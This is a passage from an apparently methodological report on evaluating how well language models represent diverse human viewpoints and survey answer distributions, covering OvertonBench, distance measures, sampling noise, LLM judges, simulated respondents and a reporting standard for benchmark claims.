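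The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans from Prolific to match the country on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of the questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' responses represented it. They also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. On average, people approved 85% of the statements written by others in their own group and 49% of those written by people outside it, so the groups reflect real differences of opinion. A response covered a viewpoint if that group rated the response at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its responses covered, averaged over the questions.

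Scores adjusted for question difficulty ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, out of 1. Together, the eight models' responses covered only 69% of viewpoints. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

The ranking depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 came last. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini came second to last.

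### What the OvertonBench score leaves out

The score measures coverage but not validity, so a model isn't penalized for including views that nobody holds. It also treats all viewpoints equally, however few people hold them. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could create a group with one member. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for a score of 0.50, but only four people (6.8% of participants) held those viewpoints. On a question about gay conversion therapy, it covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two.

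The researchers also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, on which the models averaged 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher, at 0.530.

The rule for counting a viewpoint as covered partly explains why the models did so badly with large groups. Suppose that in every group, 60% of people would rate a response 4 or 5, and the average rating is 3.6. A group with one member has a 60% chance of counting as covered. A group of 36 has about a 3% chance, because its average will nearly always be close to 3.6. Yet the large group would count as covered under the paper's definition, which requires only that a majority of the people who hold a viewpoint feel represented. Lowering the threshold for the average rating to between 3.6 and 3.9 typically reversed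 the order of about five of the 28 pairs of models, so small differences in score mean little.

The list of viewpoints is also incomplete, because with 60 people per question, a view held by 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being missed. The participants came from Prolific, so the earlier cautions about religion and experience with AI apply.

### Distance from a population's answers

For distributional pluralism, the simplest score is the total variation distance. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's share,

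TV = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the car-free streets example, residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three answers. If a model's shares are 60%, 35% and 5%, the distance is half the sum of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, which is 0.15. This is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*).

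Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ × Σ P(y) log(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ × Σ Q(y) log(Q(y) / M(y))

An answer with a share of 0 adds nothing to its sum. The table compares two hypothetical models with the same total variation distance. Model 2 is Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that never gives an answer that one person in ten chooses.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | TV | JS |
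|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Model 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.057 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes the omission more, but an omitted answer that only 2% of people chose would add just 0.01 to it. Reports should therefore separately list every answer that, say, at least 5% of a group chose and the model never gave. This check needs enough responses from the model. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, a sample of 20 responses has a 12% chance of missing it. Reports should also state the base of the logarithm. The 0.057 uses base 2, and with natural logarithms it would be 0.040.

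Neither measure accounts for the order of answers on a scale. If everyone in a group chooses "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" has a total variation distance of 1, and so does one that always answers "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein distance counts the steps between answers, so on a five-point scale it is 1 for "agree" and 4 for "disagree strongly".

A model can also score well by accident, because of how evenly a group's answers are spread. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked OLMo 3.1 32B to state the percentage of people who would give each answer to questions from the World Values Survey. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest answers to the model's percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The model tended to spread its percentages evenly, and Mongolians' answers are nearly even too. Reporting the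 score an even split would get for each group makes such cases visible.

### Steering towards a group's real answers

A test of steerable pluralism compares the model's distance from a group's answers before and after an instruction to answer as that group:

gain = D(unsteered model, group) − D(steered model, group)

D can be any of the distances above. Suppose 70% of older residents prefer response A. The model chooses A 50% of the time unsteered and 60% of the time when told to answer as an older resident. The distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, a gain of 0.10. If the instruction had moved the model to 95%, the distance would be 0.25 and the gain −0.05, because the model would have responded strongly to the instruction but become less accurate.

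A model told to simulate a group can overshoot the group's actual difference from the population. On a Pew survey question about worry over paying bills, the answers of people earning $100,000 or more differed from the population's by a distance of 0.22. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos told GPT-4o-mini to simulate such people, its answers moved in roughly the right direction but by 0.55.

Differences between groups are often small, which leaves little room for steering to help. Across 15 Pew surveys, the average distance between a group's answers and the population's was 0.039 for gender, 0.071 for party, 0.080 for race and 0.088 for religion. A model that gave the national answer for every group would therefore be fairly close to most of them. Builders should include such a model as a baseline. They should also include some questions on which the groups agree, where a well-steered model should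 barely change its answers from one group to the next.

If the instruction names a value instead of a group, there may be no survey distribution to compare with, and the test has to rely on human judges.

### Three ways to get a model's answers

Testers can measure a model's distribution of answers by reading the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B" and "C" as the first token (piece of text) of its reply, by collecting many replies and counting the answers, or by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. These methods can give very different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto asked models to answer as particular groups and measured the total variation distance from those groups' real answers (*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2024).

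| GPT-4's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| A written sequence of 30 sample answers | 0.278 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.550 |
| For comparison: an even split | 0.363 |
| For comparison: 30 perfectly random draws from the real distribution | 0.115 |

GPT-4 did worse than an even split when judged by its first-token probabilities, but much better when judged by its stated percentages. The sequence had a higher distance than the stated percentages, but 30 answers can only roughly represent any distribution, so this doesn't prove that the model is worse at sampling a distribution than at stating one.

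Liu and colleagues found similar differences in newer models. They measured how evenly each distribution was spread, from 0 (everything on one answer) to 1 (even across all answers). People's answers averaged 0.75, the models' stated percentages 0.85 and their first-token probabilities 0.32. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the highest stated percentage and the highest first-token probability were on different answers. A model can therefore correctly report that most people in a country prefer B but choose A when it answers the question itself.

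*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the exact distribution to follow. When told to flip a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model assigned heads a probability of 68%. Larger untrained models in the same comparison did no better at following stated distributions.

Sampled answers also depend on temperature. Suppose people split 60–40 between A and B, and a model gives A a first-token probability of 70%. At the standard temperature of 1, the model answers A 70% of the time, and the distance from the human split is 0.10. At temperature 0, it always answers A, and the distance is 0.40. At temperature 2, it answers A about 60% of the time, and the distance is almost 0.

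The best evidence for a claim about what users experience is a sample of ordinary replies at the settings users get. First-token probabilities can be a poor substitute, because a chatbot that reasons before it answers may reach a different conclusion. Asking a chatbot to state percentages is appropriate for testing whether it can tell a user what the public thinks.

### How averages hide failure

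Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a model gets a perfect overall score but misrepresents both groups. The two hypothetical groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer A. The model chooses A 20% of the time when it answers as the first group and 80% of the time when it answers as the second. Overall, both the people and the model choose A 50% of the time, so the distance between them is 0. Within each group, the distance is 0.6.

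Calculating the distance for each group before averaging prevents such errors from cancelling out. The builder then has to decide how to average. In the hypothetical table below, the groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the population, and lower distances are better.

| | Group 1 (80%) | Group 2 (15%) | Group 3 (5%) | Population-weighted | Equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
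| Model Y | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Model X is better on the population-weighted average, and Model Y is better on the other two measures. Choosing a measure is a value judgment. A population-weighted average counts every person equally, so a small group's poor result barely affects it. An equal-group average gives a member of Group 3 sixteen times the influence of a member of Group 1, which a builder might defend as a way to protect minorities. This average also depends on how the builder draws the groups. If Group 3 were split into two groups with the same result, Model X's average would rise to 0.25 even though the model served everyone the same as before. Judging by the worst group gives priority to the people the model serves worst, but one unreliable estimate can decide the result.

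A builder who says that a model matches a country's residents should weight each group's score by its share of the population, but should report the lowest group score when claiming that the model works for every major religious group. Readers also need every group's score, since they may prefer a different average.

### The distance a perfect model would show

Even a model that matched a group exactly would not match the survey exactly, because a sample differs from its population by chance. If n people answer and q(y) is the true share who give answer y, a perfect model's expected distance from the survey is approximately

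expected TV = Σ √( q(y) × (1 − q(y)) / (2πn) )

For an evenly split yes-or-no question, this simplifies to 0.4/√n.

| Respondents | Yes or no, evenly split | Five answers, evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a typical wave of a large US survey panel includes about 30 Black Republicans. With so few respondents, even a perfect model would appear to be off by 0.073 on an evenly split yes-or-no question, which is close to the average distance between the political parties and the population. For weighted data, n should be the effective sample size. Sampling from the model also adds noise. With 1,000 respondents, a perfect model's expected distance is 0.013, but it rises to 0.09 if the model is sampled only 20 times.

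Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out when averaged, as ordinary survey errors tend to. A perfect model tested on 100 such questions would still have an average distance of about 0.056 for a group of 50 and 0.013 for a group of 1,000, so it would appear to serve the smaller group four times worse.

Arabi and colleagues subtract a perfect sampler's expected distance from the measured one and call the remainder "excess" distance. This gives a perfect model an average of 0, but it can understate a poor model's error. Suppose a group of 50 is evenly split and the model chooses A 70% of the time. The measured distance will average about 0.20, which is correct, because chance is as likely to move the survey's result towards the model as away from it. Subtracting the expected distance of 0.056 would make the error look too small.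 It is safer to report the expected distance next to the measured one.

Builders can also make groups comparable by repeatedly drawing 50 people from each group and averaging the distances. They can instead estimate the noise by repeatedly splitting a group into random halves. The average distance between the halves is about twice the distance a perfect model would show from the whole group. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a similar check for correlations, with 1,000 random splits. On its measure of ideological differences, the halves correlated at only 0.35, which implies that even a perfect prediction would correlate at about 0.72 with the full sample.

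### Intervals for each group

The bootstrap is a practical way to put an interval around almost any score. The builder draws raters at random from the sample until there are as many as in the original, with replacement, so some raters may appear more than once and others not at all. The builder then recalculates the weights and the score, repeats the whole process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

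The builder should draw whole people, along with all their ratings. Drawing individual ratings would treat six answers from one person as answers from six people. In the earlier plan with 500 raters and 3,000 ratings, that mistake would understate the margin of error as 1.8 points instead of 2.5.

For a small group, the interval can be very wide. If 30 of 50 people prefer A and the model chooses A half the time, the measured distance is 0.10, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.24. Distances can't be negative, so the interval will almost never include 0, even for a perfect model, and a lower end above 0 is not evidence of a real error. To compare two models, the builder should score both on the same resampled people and look at the interval for the difference between their scores.

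Resampling people captures only the uncertainty due to which people were chosen. If the claim extends beyond the 60 questions in a test, the builder should resample the questions too. If the model's answers to the same question vary, the builder should also resample the answers.

Partial pooling, which MRP uses to steady the estimates for small groups, can favour a model that gives every group the same answer. In the earlier example, it lowered the estimate of one group's support for A from 80% to 61%. A model that gives every group a 50–50 answer is 0.30 from the raw result but only 0.11 from the pooled one, so a report should show both distances.

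### The worst group is often the smallest

Small groups have noisier results, so they are more likely to rank at either extreme. Noise also tends to increase measured distances, which makes small groups look worse served than they are. Even among groups of equal size, picking the one with the worst score exaggerates how badly the model serves it. If a model perfectly matches ten groups on an evenly split yes-or-no question, with 100 respondents per group, the average measured distance is 0.04, but the worst group's is typically about 0.09. A builder who wants to report the worst-served group could use half the respondents to identify it and the other half to measure how badly the model serves it.

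Testing several models multiplies the number of comparisons, so the earlier warning about false alarms applies here too. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models against the average on two versions of the score and three sets of questions, for a total of 48 tests. Twelve were significant at 5%, far more than chance would produce. Only two pass the corrected threshold of about 0.1%. Both are on the weighted score for political questions, where o4-mini was better than average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse. The correction is strict, especially for overlapping tests like these, but Gemma's below-average overall result is still much less certain than those two.

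### Ten commercial models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with all 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They put each question about values or opinions to each model 20 times, in English, and took its most common answer. The score for one person on one question was

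1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

They averaged this over the questions that every model answered. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The table shows the gaps between groups, averaged across the ten models.

| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
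| Most comfortable on their income | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

A gap of 0.09 is about half a step on a five-point scale. People with more education and less religious people also matched the models better. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, so differences in these traits did not explain the gaps.

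With so many respondents, sampling error was tiny. When the researchers resampled only people, the interval was 0.581–0.582 for GPT-5.5 and 0.608–0.609 for DeepSeek V4. When they also resampled the models' answers, the intervals widened to 0.569–0.591 and 0.594–0.650, so the narrow intervals had left out most of the uncertainty. The gaps between groups stayed about the same, so they are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

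The scores are also a poor measure of distributional pluralism, because the formula compares people's answers with a single answer from the model. Suppose a third of people choose 1 on a five-point scale, a third choose 3 and a third choose 5. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.73, while one that gives all three answers equally often scores only 0.64, even though it matches the population perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest scores, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues calculated what a model that always chose the midpoint would score for each group. They found that this tendency could not explain the main differences between groups, though it may have contributed to some.

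The researchers excluded eight questions that at least one model refused to answer in all 20 attempts. Most of these questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the scores omit some of the subjects on which people may disagree with the models most.

They also chose not to weight countries by population, to keep large countries from dominating. Countries still had unequal influence on the overall average, because each counted roughly in proportion to its number of respondents. Greece, with 2,757 respondents, counted more than Germany, with 2,420, although Germany has about eight times as many people.

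## When models stand in for human respondents or judges

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. The OvertonBench study needed 28,992 ratings to score eight models, and each new model would need thousands more. Builders therefore sometimes use a language model to rate responses, answer surveys or write preference data. Paid respondents also sometimes submit a chatbot's answers as their own without the builder's knowledge.

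### A judge that predicts people's ratings

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version of OvertonBench in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well a participant would say a response represents their view. The prompt includes the participant's own written view and their ratings of other models' responses to the same question. The researchers tested it only on the 15 political questions and averaged three predictions for each rating.

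The judge's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the average of the participant's other seven ratings, so the judge added little to what people had already supplied. It can rate a new model for existing participants, but rating responses to a new question requires new participants.

The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human scores. To calculate it, they replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and compared the new ranking with the original. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the results. But seven of the eight models kept their human scores every time, so the correlation was bound to be high. A judge that put the remaining model in a random position would average 0.84.

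A harder test is to rank all eight models by the judge's scores.

| Model | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which placed seventh with people and first with the judge. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

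Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter and having people rate the finalists. The judge's top four models include three of people's top four, while a random four would include two on average. Its top six include five of people's top six, but a random six would include 4.5 on average, so using the judge to discard the worst two models is barely better than chance.

The researchers also used the judge to score three newer models that people had not rated. GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, third of 11. If the judge overrated it as much as it overrated Claude, its true place would be ninth.

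### Why a correct ranking can hide errors for a group

A judge can rank models perfectly and still be wrong about how a minority reacts. This could happen, for example, if the judge predicted the majority's reaction for everyone.

| Average rating | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, rated by people | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Model X, rated by the judge | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
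| Model Y, rated by people | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Model Y, rated by the judge | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

People and the judge both rank Model X first overall, but the judge overrates X by two points for the minority, who prefer Y.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether the size of the judge's errors differed between groups. They found a small difference by political party and no sign of one by sex or ethnicity. This is reassuring, but the size of an error doesn't show whether the judge rated too high or too low. If the judge rated half a point too high for every Republican and half a point too low for every Democrat, the average error size would be half a point in both parties, but the gap between them would be off by a full point. An error of half a point can also push a group's average across OvertonBench's threshold for counting a viewpoint as covered.

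### Training a model to reproduce survey answers

In a simulated survey, a model predicts how a population's answers would divide. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to do this with the World Values Survey. They asked each model how someone from a given country would answer a question, and trained its first-token probabilities to match the actual shares of that country's respondents who chose each answer. The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. They then tested the models on other countries and on questions about other topics.

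Similarity here is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average similarity rose from 0.61 to 0.82. It reached 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions, which are the ones a builder would most want to simulate.

When Cao and colleagues put a randomly chosen country in the prompt instead of the right one, the trained model's similarity was still 0.79, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer survey questions. On new questions, naming the right country raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. They also found that, with or without the training, every model's answers varied less between countries than people's answers do.

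Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, corrected models' answers instead of retraining the models. They used a regression to convert the share a model gives each possible answer into an estimate of the share of people who choose it. If a model tends to give 60% when the true figure is 25%, the regression lowers that model's high figures. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised similarity to people's answers by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten examples of human distributions could be enough to train the regression.

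The correction helped some demographic groups and hurt others, and the published scores suggest it may be a poor guide to group differences. On World Values Survey questions asked without naming a group, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results scored exactly 80.3 after correction, up from between 46.5 and 75.3. This would happen if the regression gave no weight to the model's output and assigned every answer an equal share. Such a correction needs few examples and raises the average score, but it erases every difference between groups.

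### Flattening and caricature

Simulations can understate or exaggerate differences between countries. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another prefer a traditional response. A simulation that produces 55% and 45% understates the difference, while one that produces 95% and 5% exaggerates it.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, proposed a measure of this. They calculate how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, and take the mean. They then compare simulated and real answers:

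divergence preserved = mean divergence in the simulation / mean divergence among people

A result below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. Because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference, 25% means the countries' answers differ by about half as much as they should, and 400% means about twice as much.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and on a personality questionnaire in three. They generated 300 simulated respondents per country with each of three methods. In the simplest, they told the model that it was an average person born and living in the country. Another method expanded a one-line persona into a short character description. The most elaborate used a full profile, including education, religion, politics and hobbies. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on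 the World Values Survey.

| Prompt | Average error within countries | Divergence preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Average person from the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expanded one-line persona | 0.123 | 61% |
| Full profile | 0.085 | 27% |

The full profiles matched each country's answers most closely, but they also flattened the differences between countries the most, preserving 14–59% of the real divergence. This held for every model on both questionnaires. The simplest prompt always exaggerated the differences, to 184–501% of the real divergence, probably because a model answering as the "average" person from a country produces nearly the same answer every time, so a 60–40 split becomes almost unanimous.

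Ordinary accuracy scores are bad at detecting flattening because real differences between countries are small compared with the errors simulations make. When Chae and colleagues replaced each country's real answers with the six-country average, they erased all the differences between countries, but the error was only 0.022, compared with a median of 0.235 for the actual simulations.

Some of the flattening may come from the profiles, because the researchers drew traits from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was therefore no more likely to be religious than a simulated German. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of differences between countries. A simulation that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's would still score 100%, so a builder should also check that the simulation ranks the countries in the right order.

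### Answers that belong to the same person

A simulation can match a population's answers to each question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a population says religion is important, half prefers a religious reply to a message about bereavement, and 45% do both. A model that simulates the two answers independently will produce only 25% who do both. Someone building an evaluation from this simulation would wrongly conclude that religious people are no more likely than others to want a religious reply.

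Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to predict the share of people giving each answer to a question and another to fill in whole questionnaires. They then reweighted the simulated questionnaires until the shares for each question matched the first model's predictions, with the same kind of repeated adjustment as raking. In countries left out of training, this method had the same average error on single questions as a model trained on each question separately (0.014 for Qwen3.5-9B on the European Social Survey). On combinations of related answers, its error was 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the model trained on separate questions.

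This is a real improvement, but the method needs complete questionnaires from real people to train on. It reproduces relationships between survey answers, so builders who want to simulate preferences between chatbot responses would need similar data on those responses. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), also based on the European Social Survey, describes a related weakness of simulated respondents in its title.

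### Preference data written from survey answers

*PLURAL* uses language models to turn real people's answers to a values survey into preference data. The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to live or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as attending religious services.

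A model then receives one respondent's background and answers to one group of questions, and writes five everyday dilemmas. For example, an answer about the importance of family might become a question about whether to leave elderly parents to serve in the army. Each dilemma comes with a short response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. In a second stage, a model expands both responses to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

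The released dataset covers 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and has about 500,000 items, according to the paper. (Five items per person for each of 41 question groups would give 410,000.) All of these items reflect the survey answers of the same 2,000 people. With 100 respondents, an estimate for one country has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and having the model write more items per person does not reduce it.

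The survey provides real answers from a carefully drawn sample, but the generating model writes the dilemma, both responses and the arguments in them. The model also determines which response a person who gave a certain survey answer is assumed to prefer. No respondent saw the responses, so the sample's quality doesn't guarantee that this assumption is right.

The researchers checked 50 items by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers. They also found a few false details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. This check shows the model followed its instructions, but only the respondents could say whether they would choose the "preferred" response.

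A comparison with invented personas provides the best evidence that the survey answers matter. The researchers used the same two stages to write about 5,000 items from personas linked to India, then trained a model on them. This reduced the model's error by 7.0%, while training on the same number of items based on Indian survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. The generating model can therefore produce some of the gain without survey answers, but real answers add a good deal more.

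### PLURAL's error reductions and its blind test

Those errors measure the distance between a model's values and a country's scores in GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. A language model scored the tested models' answers to 900 dilemmas from 1 to 7 on each of GLOBE's nine dimensions. Training Llama 3.1 8B on all of a country's data reduced its error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India, where the average error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94). Two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian data improved by only 6–7%.

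GPT-5 Mini did the scoring and had also written some of the training data, so it may have detected values that it had expressed. Its scores agreed closely with those of two other models, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human scores, relying instead on earlier work that had validated the same prompt.

The five trained models also differed from each other by only 18% as much as the countries themselves do. A different training method raised this to 30%, so the smaller differences are not entirely due to the data. A developer could reduce the average error for every country and still end up with nearly interchangeable models.

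PLURAL's 176 participants judged which of two responses was more typical of their country without knowing which model had written each. Of the participants, 104 compared the trained model's responses with the original model's, and 72 compared them with those of a model trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of real people's choices described earlier.

| How often people chose the PLURAL model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
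|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Against the Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

Neither the overall 57% nor either result for Brazil was statistically significant. The test also used the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary prompts. About three-quarters of the participants were men, and none of the Indians or Brazilians was 60 or older.

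Participants also said which response better matched their own values, but the researchers did not report those answers because they considered the sample too small. The published result therefore shows only that people in India and Japan found the trained model's responses more typical of their country, not that they would rather use the model.

### AI-written answers from paid respondents

A builder who recruits people online may still receive answers written by a chatbot. The rates of suspected chatbot use reported earlier (6% to about 20% on most panels, and 41% on one) are based on signs rather than proof, so the true rates could be higher or lower. An answer written with a chatbot might also express the person's own view, as when someone writing in a second language uses one to polish their wording.

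When human respondents use chatbots to write their answers, chatbots look more representative than they are, and the error grows as more respondents do this. Suppose 40% of people prefer a traditional response, but chatbots choose it only 5% of the time. The true distance between people and chatbots is 0.35. If chatbots write 20% of the "human" answers, measured support falls to 33% and the distance to 0.28. If they write 41%, measured support falls to 26% and the distance to 0.21.

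A low overall rate of fake respondents can hide a high rate in a small group. If a survey of 1,000 respondents includes 50 members of a minority and 50 bots that claim to be members, only 5% of the sample is fake, but half of the respondents who claim to belong to the minority are. People who run bots have the same incentive as careless respondents to claim membership in hard-to-find groups.

Panels that invite people by post make it harder for one person to open many accounts, though a real member can still paste in a chatbot's reply. For an important claim about a small group, it is worth interviewing some members in person and comparing their answers with those collected online. Builders who remove suspicious answers should report how many they removed from each group. Written answers need particular care in a study like OvertonBench, where a statement written by a chatbot could become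 a "viewpoint" and then part of the judge's prompt.

### A rule for replacing people

A model should replace people from a group only after it has matched answers from that group that were not used to train the model or write its prompt. Published survey results are a weak test because they may have been in the model's pretraining data. If the model will judge chatbot responses, the test should compare its judgments with people's judgments of such responses.

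The builder should choose the groups and the largest acceptable error in advance. Wu and Bodhwani showed that a perfect overall match can hide large errors that cancel out, so the builder should check the size and direction of the error for each group. Simulated surveys should also reproduce the size and order of the differences between groups.

The model should also beat simple alternatives, such as a participant's average rating or the national distribution of answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey respondents, sets a good example. It calculates its human distributions and demographic baseline from the full surveys, although it gives the models only about 100 respondents per question.

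Suppose the largest acceptable average error is 0.2 points on a five-point rating scale, and the judge's errors for individual people have a standard deviation of 0.9. With about 310 people from a group, the builder can measure the judge's average error for that group with a margin of error of 0.1 points. The judge then passes if its measured error is at most 0.1 in either direction, because the whole margin stays within the limit. With 30 people, the margin would be about 0.3, so no result could pass, and finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

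A judge's pass applies only to the kinds of questions and models in the test. The OvertonBench judge was accurate for DeepSeek V3 and badly wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a builder should collect new human ratings whenever the tested models or the judge change. If a judge passes for seven groups and fails for an eighth, the builder can use it for the seven and keep asking people in the eighth.

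## A sampling, weighting and reporting standard, applied to existing benchmarks

The evidence an evaluation needs depends on what its builder wants to claim. Showing that a training method can tell two kinds of simulated user apart takes no survey at all, while showing that a chatbot serves the British public takes a very good one. Three levels cover most of what developers want to say:

- **Level 1, a method claim:** a method can recover differences between users.
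- **Level 2, a group claim:** a model serves the groups of people who tested it.
- **Level 3, a population claim:** a model serves a whole population, most of whom never took part in the test.

Researchers often make vague claims about pluralism. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against, though some of the others had different aims.

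### What each claim requires

A synthetic split of preferences is enough to support a claim about a method. The builder has to report who or what constructed the preferences, how large the groups are, and how consistently the simulated users answer. The test also needs prompts outside the training data, a single shared model as a baseline, and a result for each group. Ideally, the group sizes and inconsistency rates come from surveys of real people.

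*PLURAL* reports a good check of this kind. A classifier trained to guess which of five countries a respondent came from was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the model-written preference data, compared with 20% for random guessing. The preference data therefore kept most of the differences between countries. A method claim becomes invalid when the builder extends it to people, as in "users preferred our model". It is also invalid if the only judge is the model that wrote the preferences, because that model may be recognizing its own style.

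To support a claim about a group, a benchmark needs real members of that group to judge the model's actual responses or answer the same questions as the model. The builder should define the groups in advance and report an interval for each one. A reasonable minimum is an effective sample of 100 people for any group that gets its own result, and about 400 if small differences matter. Even 100 can be too few to rank similar models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew samples of 100 participants and used each sample's ratings to rank 21 models. These samples barely separated the top ten.

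Ideally, the builder also repeats some questions and includes topics on which the groups agree. A group claim is invalid if the builder chose the groups after seeing the results, kept only majority labels, or used a model in place of people without checking it for that group. A test on Prolific can show what conservatives on Prolific prefer, but "conservatives prefer" is a claim about all conservatives.

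A population claim needs everything a group claim needs, plus a named population, a defensible sample, weights, and a check against outside figures that the builder did not use for weighting. A probability sample is the obvious choice, but an opt-in sample can support a provisional claim if the builder weights it on traits related to the topic and the weighted sample passes several outside checks, including one on attitudes. If the weighted sample misses known figures by 6 points on average, a 4-point lead for one model is not evidence that the model is ahead. The claim is also invalid if it covers people who had no chance to take part, such as those who are offline or speak another language. Repeating the analysis with other plausible weights, as Wu and Bodhwani suggest, is desirable but not required.

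Group results are needed even when results for the whole population are good. Kirk and colleagues let different samples of 100 Americans pick their favourite model, then measured how well each choice suited everyone else. All-white samples seemed to choose at least as well as representative samples for the US sample as a whole, but their choices were worse for non-white people.

### A reporting checklist

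Much of the checklist below comes from three published proposals, including Wu and Bodhwani's minimum reporting standard and the ethics code of AAPOR, the pollsters' association. The code lists what members must disclose about a survey. For opt-in samples, they may report a measure of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind it.

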